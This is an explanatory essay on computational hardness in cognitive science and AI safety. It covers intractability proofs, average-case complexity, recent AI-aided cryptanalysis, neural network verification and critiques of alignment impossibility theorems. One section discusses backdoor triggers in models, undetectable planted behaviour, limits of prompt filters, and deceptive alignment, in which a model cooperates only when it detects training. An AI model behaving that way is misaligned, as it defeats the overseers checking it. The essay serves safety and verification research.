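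Some cognitive scientists explain human thought as Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities on evidence. When critics objected that the computations are intractable, these scientists often replied that the brain only approximates them. In a 2011 letter titled *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij answered that for many of these models approximation is intractable too. Modellers therefore have to say which restrictions on the inputs make the task feasible.

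Whether approximation helps depends on the kind of error one can accept. If each variable is set by tossing a fair coin, the three-clause formula from the first section comes out true with probability 5/8. For an unsatisfiable formula the probability is 0, and for a satisfiable one with n variables it is at least 1/2ⁿ. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of 1,000 would be 0 exactly when the true value is 0, so computing it would solve satisfiability. An estimate within 0.01 is easy to get, since about 26,500 random settings give one with 99% confidence, however many variables there are. But Bayesian inference requires conditional probabilities, such as the probability that x is true given that the formula is. If only one setting in 2¹⁰⁰ satisfies the formula, random sampling will practically never find it.

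The remaining way is to restrict the inputs. In 2-SAT each clause has two entries, so (x or y) means that if x is false then y is true, and if y is false then x is true. A computer can follow chains of these implications quickly. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the implications force some variable to be false if it is true and true if it is false. With three entries per clause, x being false forces only "y or z", which doesn't determine either variable, so the computer can't continue the chain. Anyone can see at a glance whether a formula belongs to 2-SAT, which makes this restriction much more useful for recognizing in advance that a case is tractable than the existence of a proofdoor.

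### A disputed proof about human-like AI

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) made one of the boldest uses of a hardness result in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they formally prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

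In one thought experiment, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and something a human might do in it. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves acceptably in new situations more often than random guessing would. The margin can be as small as 1/n^d for some constant d, where n is the size of the situation's description. She doesn't have to find such a program every time.

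The proof reduces a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance to Ingenia's task. In this problem, the samples are strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and we are promised that either some short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which. If Ingenia had a method that always worked, we could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is hard, so Ingenia has no such method.

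Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D means the distribution of human behaviour in the task description but any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently in the proof. The reduction needs the second meaning, because the labels in Perfect-vs-Chance may have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour and failed on everything else would be no use for solving Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof doesn't rule it out.

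Guerzhoy shows that the proof must be flawed by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection. Every step of the proof still holds, yet neural networks learned to classify those images in 2012. The proof would also imply that no one can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete, without checking whether it is a 2-SAT formula.

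One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones whose outputs nobody can learn to predict, which would make parts of human behaviour unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people do such calculations with pen and paper, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave them out, the task may be hard, but it is no longer clear why it matters. A repaired proof would also have to account for the built-in biases of particular learning methods, such as those that make convolutional networks good with images.

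Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that Ingenia's ideal conditions make her task easier than the real one, so its difficulty is a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. The conditions do make her task easier in some respects, but requiring her method to work for every distribution makes it harder. Van Rooij and colleagues don't show that her task is, overall, no harder than learning from people.

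Guerzhoy is right about the proof. The theorem is sound as a statement about general-purpose learning, and a report of a talk by van Rooij in Neerlandistiek (2024) gives a more defensible version, that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". With that qualification, the conclusion about decoys no longer follows, because every actual learning method makes such assumptions. The theorem's standard of success is also so low that, if it did apply to human behaviour, it would be hard to explain how language models predict people's next words far better than chance. If no finite system can contradict the theorem because it concerns growth as n increases, then the theorem can't show that any finite system is a decoy either.

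None of this proves that human-like AI is learnable, as Guerzhoy stresses. To show that it isn't, one would need a mathematical description of how people behave and a proof that data that fit it are hard to learn from.

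## Problems that are hard in the typical case

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it gives no reason to expect failure on the instances one will meet in practice. Expecting failure there requires a stronger property, hardness on average, which means that every efficient algorithm fails on most instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. Whether a problem has this property depends heavily on the distribution. Half of all whole numbers are even, so a program can instantly find a factor of a random number about half the time, but nobody knows how to factor the product of two random 300-digit primes in a reasonable time.

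Leonid Levin gave the first general definition of "easy on average" in the 1980s, and *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) restates it more intuitively. The algorithm receives an instance of length n and an allowance δ. It may give up on a share δ of the instances but must be right on all the others, and its running time may grow only polynomially in n and 1/δ. For example, if it takes n²/δ steps, reducing the share of failures from 1% to 0.01% makes it 100 times slower.

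Averaging the running time over all inputs can give odd results. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on all but one in 2ⁿ inputs, and 2ⁿ steps on the rest. Its average is about n + 1 steps, which looks fast. If a second algorithm takes the square of the first one's time on each input, its average is about n² + 2ⁿ steps, which looks intractable, although both algorithms are fast on almost every input.

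A problem can miss Levin's standard and still be easy 99% of the time, if efficient algorithms always fail on the other 1%. Cryptographers need much more hardness than this, so they rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on almost every input. If someone picks a random n-bit x and publishes f(x), any efficient algorithm's chance of finding an input with the same output must, for every k, fall below 1/nᵏ once n is large enough. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find an input that produces f(x), since such an input is short and easy to check.

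### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, none of which anyone could rule out in 1995. They differ in how far we could recognize hard instances in advance.

| World | What is true there | Recognizing hard instances |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as good | NP has no hard instances to recognize |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | NP-hardness doesn't predict failure on typical instances |
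| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | We can predict failure on random instances of some problems |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | We can also create hard instances whose answers we know |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Strangers can agree in public on a problem that only they can solve |

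Impagliazzo illustrates them with the schoolteacher who told the young Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. He calls the teacher Grouse and imagines him trying to get revenge by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can show the class. In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day, and a year to find one that takes him more than a month.

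Some problems may still be hard in Heuristica, because the time to solve a problem there may depend on how long it took to think up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution leads to the next problem. The total time spent then triples with every problem. If the first took a minute to think up, a chain of 20 would take more than 6,000 years. A trained neural network is also the product of a very long computation, so questions about such networks might be hard even in Heuristica.

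In Pessiland, Grouse can easily set problems that defeat Gauss, but he can't solve them either. Suppose Grouse had a quick method that turned random bits into a hard problem with a known answer. Because Pessiland has no one-way functions, Gauss could run the method backwards to recover the random bits, then use them to find the answer.

Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, because RSA, the best-known public-key system, appeared to be secure. But he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". Confidence in it came from twenty years of failure to find a good factoring method, and those methods had improved greatly in that time. In July 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green still considered Minicrypt possible. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he thought that because the world is changing its encryption anyway, there could be no better time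 for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless AI undermines all the hard problems or we live in Minicrypt.

### Linking the worst case to the typical case

P ≠ NP rules out Algorithmica but not Heuristica, where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Ordinary reductions don't rule out Heuristica either, because the instances they produce are very unusual. The reduction from 3-SAT to Independent Set, for example, produces graphs made of linked triangles, and random graphs practically never look like that. An algorithm could therefore fail on all of these graphs and still succeed on almost every random graph. Impagliazzo also cites an oracle relative to which every problem in NP is easy on most instances, but some are still hard in the worst case. A proof that worst-case hardness in NP implies average-case hardness would therefore have to use techniques that don't relativize.

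For some problems, though, a program can disguise any instance as a random one. When the successive powers of 2 are divided by 11, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1. The discrete logarithm problem is to find the exponent from the remainder, so the answer for 9 is 6. A program can disguise the 9 by picking a random exponent, say 3, and multiplying 9 by 2³. The result, 72, leaves the remainder 6. If a solver finds that this remainder comes from the ninth power, subtracting 3 from 9 gives the original answer, 6.

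The disguised number is equally likely to be any number on the list, whatever the original was. With a large prime in place of 11, a program that solved 1% of instances could be used to solve any instance, after about 100 disguises on average. So if any instances are hard for efficient programs, nearly all of them must be.

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found a link of this kind for lattices, which are infinite regular grids of points in many dimensions. The hard problem is to find a short step from one point of a given lattice to another. Ajtai's random problem is to combine many lists of n random numbers, adding or subtracting each list only a few times, so that every position sums to zero modulo some number q. He proved that a program that solves this for random lists can be used to find nearly shortest steps in *every* n-dimensional lattice. The reduction blurs the positions of lattice points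 until they look like random lists, and a small combination that cancels these lists gives a short step in the original lattice.

In 2005, Oded Regev extended the idea to learning with errors, a problem better suited to encryption. The task is to find a list of secret numbers from published totals. Each total is the sum of the secret numbers multiplied by known random coefficients, plus a small random error. For example, if the secret is (2, 5), the coefficients are 3 and 4, and arithmetic is modulo 17, the correct total is 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 26, or 9 modulo 17, but the published total might be 10. Without the errors, anyone could find the secret by elimination. Regev proved that an efficient method for solving random instances with errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating even the hardest instances of certain lattice problems.

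These theorems still don't derive average-case hardness from P ≠ NP. They guarantee only steps within some polynomial factor of the shortest, and for factors above about √n this approximate problem is in both NP and coNP, so it can't be NP-hard unless NP = coNP. Its hardness is a separate conjecture. The reductions also lose too much efficiency to justify any particular key size, so designers choose sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attack needs.

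### How verdicts expire

Estimates based on the best known attack go out of date. Impagliazzo warned in 1995 that nobody could be certain which key sizes would be safe in 20 years, and noted that someone had recently broken a key of the size first guessed to be safe.

The record for factoring an RSA challenge number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. The 2020 computation took 2,700 years of processor-core time, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). On 3 September, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of AI coding agents. This took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, at a cost of $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu used a known algorithm, but better engineering cut the cost of its most expensive stage to about a tenth. Later that month,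 Steve Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with help from Claude, using up to 2,048 graphics chips, as Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026) reports.

The 2,048-bit RSA keys in ordinary use are still far too large to factor in practice. Factoring one would take about 2¹¹² operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, which is about four billion times the 2⁸⁰ needed for a 1,024-bit key.

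Even when a problem is correctly judged intractable, an attacker may not need to solve it. Researchers at UC San Diego and Inria Nancy showed in autumn 2026 that an attacker can forge some RSA signatures without factoring the key. According to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации*, their attack on a 1,024-bit key took about 1,380 core-years, whereas factoring it would take at least 500,000. The attacker needs temporary access to a device that applies the secret key to any number it receives, and most systems don't allow this.

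SIKE, a candidate for encryption that would withstand quantum computers, failed much more suddenly. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on one processor core. They used a theorem from 1997 to exploit extra information about the secret that SIKE keys included. The attack doesn't solve the general problem that inspired the scheme. The US standards agency NIST found out in time, as it did with several other candidates, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). HAWK, a later candidate for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review when an Anthropic model improved the best attack on it in 60 hours of work. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes the effect as cutting HAWK's key strength in half.

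The refutation of ETH in October 2026 broke no encryption in use. ETH was a claim about the worst case of 3-SAT, and factoring already had subexponential algorithms, so RSA never depended on it. When Ryan Williams asked OpenAI early on whether encryption was affected, the company had checked and was reasonably confident that it wasn't, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*. But the refutation did lead to slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*.

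On 30 November Anthropic published a separate quantum attack on some structured lattice problems. Two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on closely related problems. The algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time as the building blocks of the lattice grow, but the standards keep those blocks at a fixed size and gain security by using more of them. A review group of cryptographers cited by IT-Administrator found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not break the smallest versions. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its result "a limited signal" that someone could find weaknesses in structured lattices in future, but said that three companion papers had increased its confidence in unstructured ones. A reduction from the worst case gives little reassurance if the worst case turns out to be easier than expected.

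### Hidden behaviour in learned models

Cryptographic assumptions also limit what anyone can find out about a neural network. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and normally otherwise. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether a defender can recognize a trigger when it arrives. They define success by a game about some class of functions that return yes or no:

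1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class that differs from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a fresh random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability one-half, and has to tell which.

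The defender can read the full description of the function. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy. The trigger must be random because attackers who could choose it could make the two cases look exactly alike.

With unlimited computing time, success depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The best strategy fails with probability roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the attacker may change. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, the chance of failure is about one in a million, times some constant.

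The defender labels a random sample with the suspect function, learns a new function from the sample, and compares the two functions on the input in question. The sample is small enough that it will usually contain none of the inputs on which the attacker changed the function's output, so the new function tends to behave like the original. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

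In general this takes exponential time. A class of functions is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, find a nearly correct function from random labelled examples. The defender can use that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable if ε is small enough. Some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, but the only examples Christiano and colleagues have are contrived.

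Defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree answers by following a path of yes/no tests to a leaf, and when inputs are uniformly random, few of them reach a deep leaf. The original and altered trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. If both leaves were shallow, the trees would disagree on more inputs than the attacker is allowed to change. Because the trigger is random, its leaf in the original tree is usually shallow, so its leaf in the altered tree must be deep. The defender only has to run the tree once and check how deep the path goes.

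For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, no polynomial-time defender can tell whether an input is a trigger noticeably better than by tossing a coin. This theorem assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that one can efficiently scramble programs so that no efficient test can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equivalent programs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always succeed. The question can therefore be answerable in principle but not in practice, even when the trigger is random.

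In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that some models can contain planted behaviour that no efficient test can detect. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist or, for testers who can read the model's weights, that a lattice problem is hard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, presented at ICLR in 2026, proves under cryptographic hardness assumptions that some language models have no efficient filter for harmful prompts, and that filtering outputs is intractable in one natural setting.

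Both theorems show that someone can deliberately build such models, but they provide little information about models trained in the ordinary way. The ICLR paper nevertheless concludes that filters outside a model cannot achieve safety. This follows if safety means a guarantee covering every possible model, but the theorems don't show how often filters will fail on the models developers actually train.

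Christiano and colleagues are more careful about applying their result to ordinary training. They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated function like the one in their proof, though a trained model might well be hard to read in a looser sense. Their game uses a random trigger, which has no counterpart in deceptive alignment, so defence is harder there than in the game. But developers have access to the whole training process, including the data, which may be enough to detect a trigger even in an obfuscated model.

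## Checking that a neural network is safe on every input

The defender in the backdoor game only has to judge one input at a time. Before deploying a network, developers would prefer a guarantee that no input will make it misbehave. Researchers in neural network verification try to provide such guarantees, and theorists have worked out how hard this is for several kinds of network.

### The question a verifier has to answer

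A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

The verification problem is to decide whether a given network maps any input in a given region to an output in a forbidden region. Linear inequalities such as x ≤ 3 describe both regions. One example is ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Five inputs describe the situation, five outputs score the possible advisories, and the aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score. The input region might contain all situations in which another aircraft is close by and straight ahead, and the forbidden region all outputs in which "no turn needed" scores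 lowest.

If the answer is yes, the network is unsafe, and anyone can confirm this by running the offending input through it. That input is a short proof only if it has few digits, and inputs are real numbers, which can have billions. Guy Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, but they didn't show that every unsafe network has a violating input with few digits. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) fill this gap by using a different proof, a list of which ReLU nodes pass their input through and which return 0. Given this list, every node computes a linear function, so finding a violating input becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. A linear program that has a solution also has one with few digits, so every unsafe network does have a short violating input.

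Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore in NP, and deciding whether the network has no violations is in coNP, like other claims that a single counterexample can refute.

The difficulty comes entirely from the ReLU nodes. A network with k of them has at most 2^k on/off patterns, so a computer can check it by solving at most that many linear programs. This is quick for 10 nodes but hopeless for 300, the number in each ACAS Xu network.

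### From a formula to a network

To show that verification is NP-hard, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT formulas into networks, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The translation uses units for the three logical operations:

- NOT is 1 − a.
- OR is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three entries are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- AND adds up the outputs of the OR units. The sum equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true.

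A network also accepts values other than 0 and 1. Linear inequalities can't exclude these, because any region they describe that contains both 0 and 1 also contains everything in between. The network therefore needs to detect them separately for each variable. Sälzer and Lange use ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) − ½. The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between a and ½, so the result is 0 only if a is 0 or 1.

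Take the three-clause formula from earlier sections:

(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or not z)

An output is forbidden if the sum is 3 and every detector returns 0.

| x, y, z | OR units | Sum | Detectors | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | No |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | No |
| ½, ½, ½ | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | −½, −½, −½ | No |

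The input in the first row violates the safety property and also satisfies the formula. In general, such a network can produce a forbidden output exactly when its formula is satisfiable.

In the last row, only the detectors prevent a false alarm. Katz and colleagues had used a different detector, ReLU(ε − a) + ReLU(a + ε − 1) for some small ε. Its output was supposed to lie between 0 and ε only when a was within ε of 0 or 1. But if ε is 0.1 and a is ½, both terms are 0, so ½ passes. Setting every variable to ½ then makes every OR unit return 1, even for the formula made of all eight possible clauses on x, y and z, which no setting satisfies. Katz and colleagues corrected the mistake in a later version, and Sälzer and Lange also repaired it in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

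Sälzer and Lange also proved that verification is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer between the inputs and the output. For the example, their network computes

|x − ½| + |y − ½| + |z − ½| − (penalties for false clauses),

where each distance takes two ReLU nodes and each penalty takes one. The penalty for the first clause, for instance, is ReLU(1 − x − y − z). If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, each distance is at most ½, and only 0 and 1 reach that value. Penalties can only lower the total. So the output reaches 1.5 exactly when all the inputs are 0 or 1 and no clause is false. The four inputs in the table give 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

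A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m ReLU nodes, and certifying that the output never reaches n/2 is equivalent to proving that the formula is unsatisfiable. Because the network is so small, ETH implied that a verifier needs time exponential in the number of ReLU nodes, N. ETH has since been refuted, but SH, a weaker conjecture from 1990 that is still open, would also rule out a verifier that takes 2^(N^0.99) steps. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and constant is 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

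An approximate answer can be just as hard to get. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly, and we want to know the smallest change to the image that would make it go wrong. We measure the size of a change by adding up how much each pixel value changes. Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proved in 2018 that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the size of the smallest change to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For a network with a million neurons, the factor is about 13.7.

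### How the verdict changes with the architecture

Language models are transformers, which read text of varying length and use attention to combine information from different positions. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified kind with unique-hard attention, in which each position finds the single other position with the highest score and copies its contents. They ask whether any text, of any length, makes the transformer answer yes. If "yes" stands for a forbidden behaviour, this amounts to asking whether the transformer is safe on every text.

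The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, because a small transformer can check a very long text for consistency. For example, a text might start 0000a#0001b#0010a# and continue up to 1111. At each # sign, the transformer can attend to the previous # and check that the number has gone up by one. With N-bit numbers, only texts that run through all 2^N of them pass. The numbers can then serve as column labels in a table with many rows. Each cell attends to the most recent cell with the same label, directly above it, and checks that the two fit together. As in Cook's proof, the table can record the run of a machine, and here the machine can use exponential memory.

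The shortest text that makes the transformer output yes can therefore have at least 2^(2^n) symbols, even though the transformer's size is polynomial in n. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ symbols. Checking whether two such transformers always give the same output is also EXPSPACE-complete, so confirming that an update has left a model's behaviour unchanged is equally hard.

Bergsträßer and colleagues also report two results by Marco Sälzer and coauthors, which fill in the second and fourth rows here:

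| Model | Inputs | Finding a violation is | Conjecture needed for intractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward ReLU network | A fixed number of values | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Fixed-precision transformer mixing soft and hard attention | Text of any length | NEXP-hard | None |
| Unique-hard-attention transformer | Text of any length | EXPSPACE-complete | None |
| Softmax transformer with unbounded precision | Text of any length | Undecidable | None |

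Because of the hierarchy theorems, the second and third verdicts don't depend on any unproven assumption. Rice's theorem implies that the problem is also undecidable, as in the last row, for any class of models that can run arbitrary programs.

The lower rows do not prove that language models in use are harder to verify than image classifiers, because those results depend on inputs of unlimited length and a deployed model reads only a limited number of symbols. With that limit, a violating text is short enough to write down and check by running the model, so deciding whether one exists is in NP again, provided the limit counts towards the size of the instance. Real models also use softmax attention, which blends information from many positions instead of picking one. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly fixed-precision softmax transformers can describe such languages, and whether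 training would produce a transformer that contains these enormous counters.

### What verifiers do in practice

Most leading verifiers use branch and bound. Suppose a network takes a number a between −1 and 1 and returns ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), and we want to certify that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2, but this bound is too loose to certify 1.5. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, a ≥ 0 and a < 0. In each case one term is 0 and the other is at most 1, so the output is at most 1 and the property holds.

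Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. A verifier can enclose each undecided ReLU between straight lines. For a between −1 and 1, ReLU(a) is at most (a + 1)/2 and ReLU(−a) is at most (1 − a)/2, so their sum is at most 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts such lines to tighten its bounds, and splits cases where the bounds are still too loose. In the worst case, such a verifier has to split on every undecided ReLU, which again gives 2^k cases.

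α,β-CROWN won the sixth annual verification competition in July 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, borrows conflict-driven clause learning from satisfiability solvers. A correct verdict earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. Each set of tasks had a total time limit of six hours, which left a minute or two for most individual tasks. Here are four of the 25 sets:

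| Networks | Parameters | Property to check | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the right label | 20 seconds |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about which advisory to give | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | No change of up to 1/255 in each colour value alters the label | 100 seconds |
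| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to the image do not alter the label | 100 seconds |

Checking the ACAS Xu properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had a trillion in 2025, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. Those transformers had only two or three layers, and each labelled only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

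The properties are also far narrower than what alignment researchers mean by "safe". The safeNLP tasks come closest, since one of their two classifiers detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. A guarantee about the classifier doesn't cover sentences whose numbers fall outside the box of inputs checked, or anything the chatbot then says.

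NP-hardness doesn't explain why verifiers stop at these sizes. A network with a few thousand ReLU nodes, built by the 3-SAT translation, can be too hard to verify in practice, while a much larger one is easy if simple bounds settle the question. The difficulty depends on the network's form as well as the function it computes. One set of tasks comes from a program called Relusplitter, which makes a network harder to verify without changing its function by replacing nodes that are always on or always off with nodes that can be either.

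The competition also uses the reduction to look for bugs in verifiers. Its SAT ReLU tasks are random 3-SAT formulas of up to 100 variables, translated into networks with one hidden layer. The organizers know which half of the formulas are satisfiable, so they can tell when a verifier gives a wrong answer. Another set contains only unsafe networks, some with violations hidden from the usual search methods, so a verifier that answers "safe" probably has a bug.

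### Theorems about alignment itself

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites two recent papers that apply these results directly to alignment. He acknowledges that they concern the worst case and don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that verifying the safety of a capable AI system is coNP-complete. The proof turns a formula into a system that acts safely on an input if the formula is true there and unsafely otherwise, so the system is safe on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology. Yao defines safety as no harm on any input and assumes that a capable system can carry out any yes/no rule on any m inputs. That assumption is too weak for the proof, because a formula with m variables has 2^m possible inputs and the system must match the formula on all of them. The conclusion still holds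 for neural networks, since they can compute any formula, but it restates the known hardness of verification with "safe" in place of "true".

Yao claims that the barrier remains if we tolerate a few errors, but the theorem covers only tolerances below 2^−m, where m is the number of input bits. A single bad input already gives an error rate of 2^−m, so a lower tolerance allows no errors at all. Yao argues that powerful systems will have to fail less than once in a billion times, and that verifying this is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. One in a billion is below 2^−m only if m is at most 29, and a computer can test all 537 million inputs of a 29-bit system. For larger systems, the theorem doesn't apply to that tolerance, and about 4.6 billion random tests without a failure would show, with 99% confidence, that the error rate on inputs drawn the same way is below one in a billion.

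Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable, misaligned system would seek out the rare inputs on which it can do harm. That is a good reason to want a guarantee for every input instead of an average. But coNP-hardness is about the networks that are hardest to verify, and a network that is dangerous on rare inputs may still be easy to verify. Yao doesn't argue that training tends to produce hard-to-verify networks, which would be needed to connect the danger of rare inputs to the hardness result.

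Another of Yao's theorems states that robustly safe networks have measure zero, meaning that randomly chosen weights would practically never give one. Yao tries to prove this by showing that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. This argument fails for any network whose safety margin is larger than required. Yao assumes that the margin changes continuously with the weights, so a small enough change leaves such a network safe.

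*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that a verifier of alignment can have any two of three properties, soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time. The argument assumes that the class of possible systems is very expressive and that, for any finite set of test inputs, an aligned system and a misaligned one could behave identically on all of them.

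The first of Agarwal's two theorems restates Katz and colleagues' result that, if P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks is tractable. The second applies Rice's theorem to models that can run any program. Agarwal acknowledges that both underlying results are well established, and that deployed language models fall under the first theorem because their context windows and numerical precision are finite.

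According to the second theorem, a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete, because it has time to try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with systems that output 1 whenever the input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds some threshold. A system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs except on inputs between those two numbers, so a verifier that tries no input in that range can't tell them apart.

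However, Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a verifier that can read the threshold only has to compare it with 0.05. The theorem is about auditors who can send queries but can't see the weights, and for them it holds whether or not P = NP. If P = NP, a verifier that can read a ReLU network's weights could search for violations of the kind described above in polynomial time, so Agarwal's claim that the barrier would remain is wrong for such a verifier. With access to the weights, the trilemma adds nothing to the hardness results it starts from.

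Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, announces a similar result about instructions. Each variable becomes an ambiguous term with two possible meanings, each clause becomes a constraint on those meanings, and deciding whether any reading satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete. This again shows that some collections of instructions are hard to interpret, but not that the ones people give to AI systems are.

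### Giving up completeness

Agarwal's trilemma is most useful as a list of properties a developer can give up. Completeness is usually the least dangerous of the three to lose, because an incomplete verifier still never certifies an unsafe network. It returns either "safe" or "don't know", and it can run in polynomial time.

To show the drawback, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden nodes to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A verifier that used simple interval bounds, like the first step in the example above, certified the property for up to 49% of that region, but its result was inconclusive at 64% and above. This is weak evidence about what sound verifiers can achieve in general, because a complete verifier could handle a network this small, and splitting the region into smaller boxes would tighten the interval bounds. The trained network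 also classified only 95% of test points correctly, so the property may be false in part of the region, in which case a sound verifier could not certify all of it.

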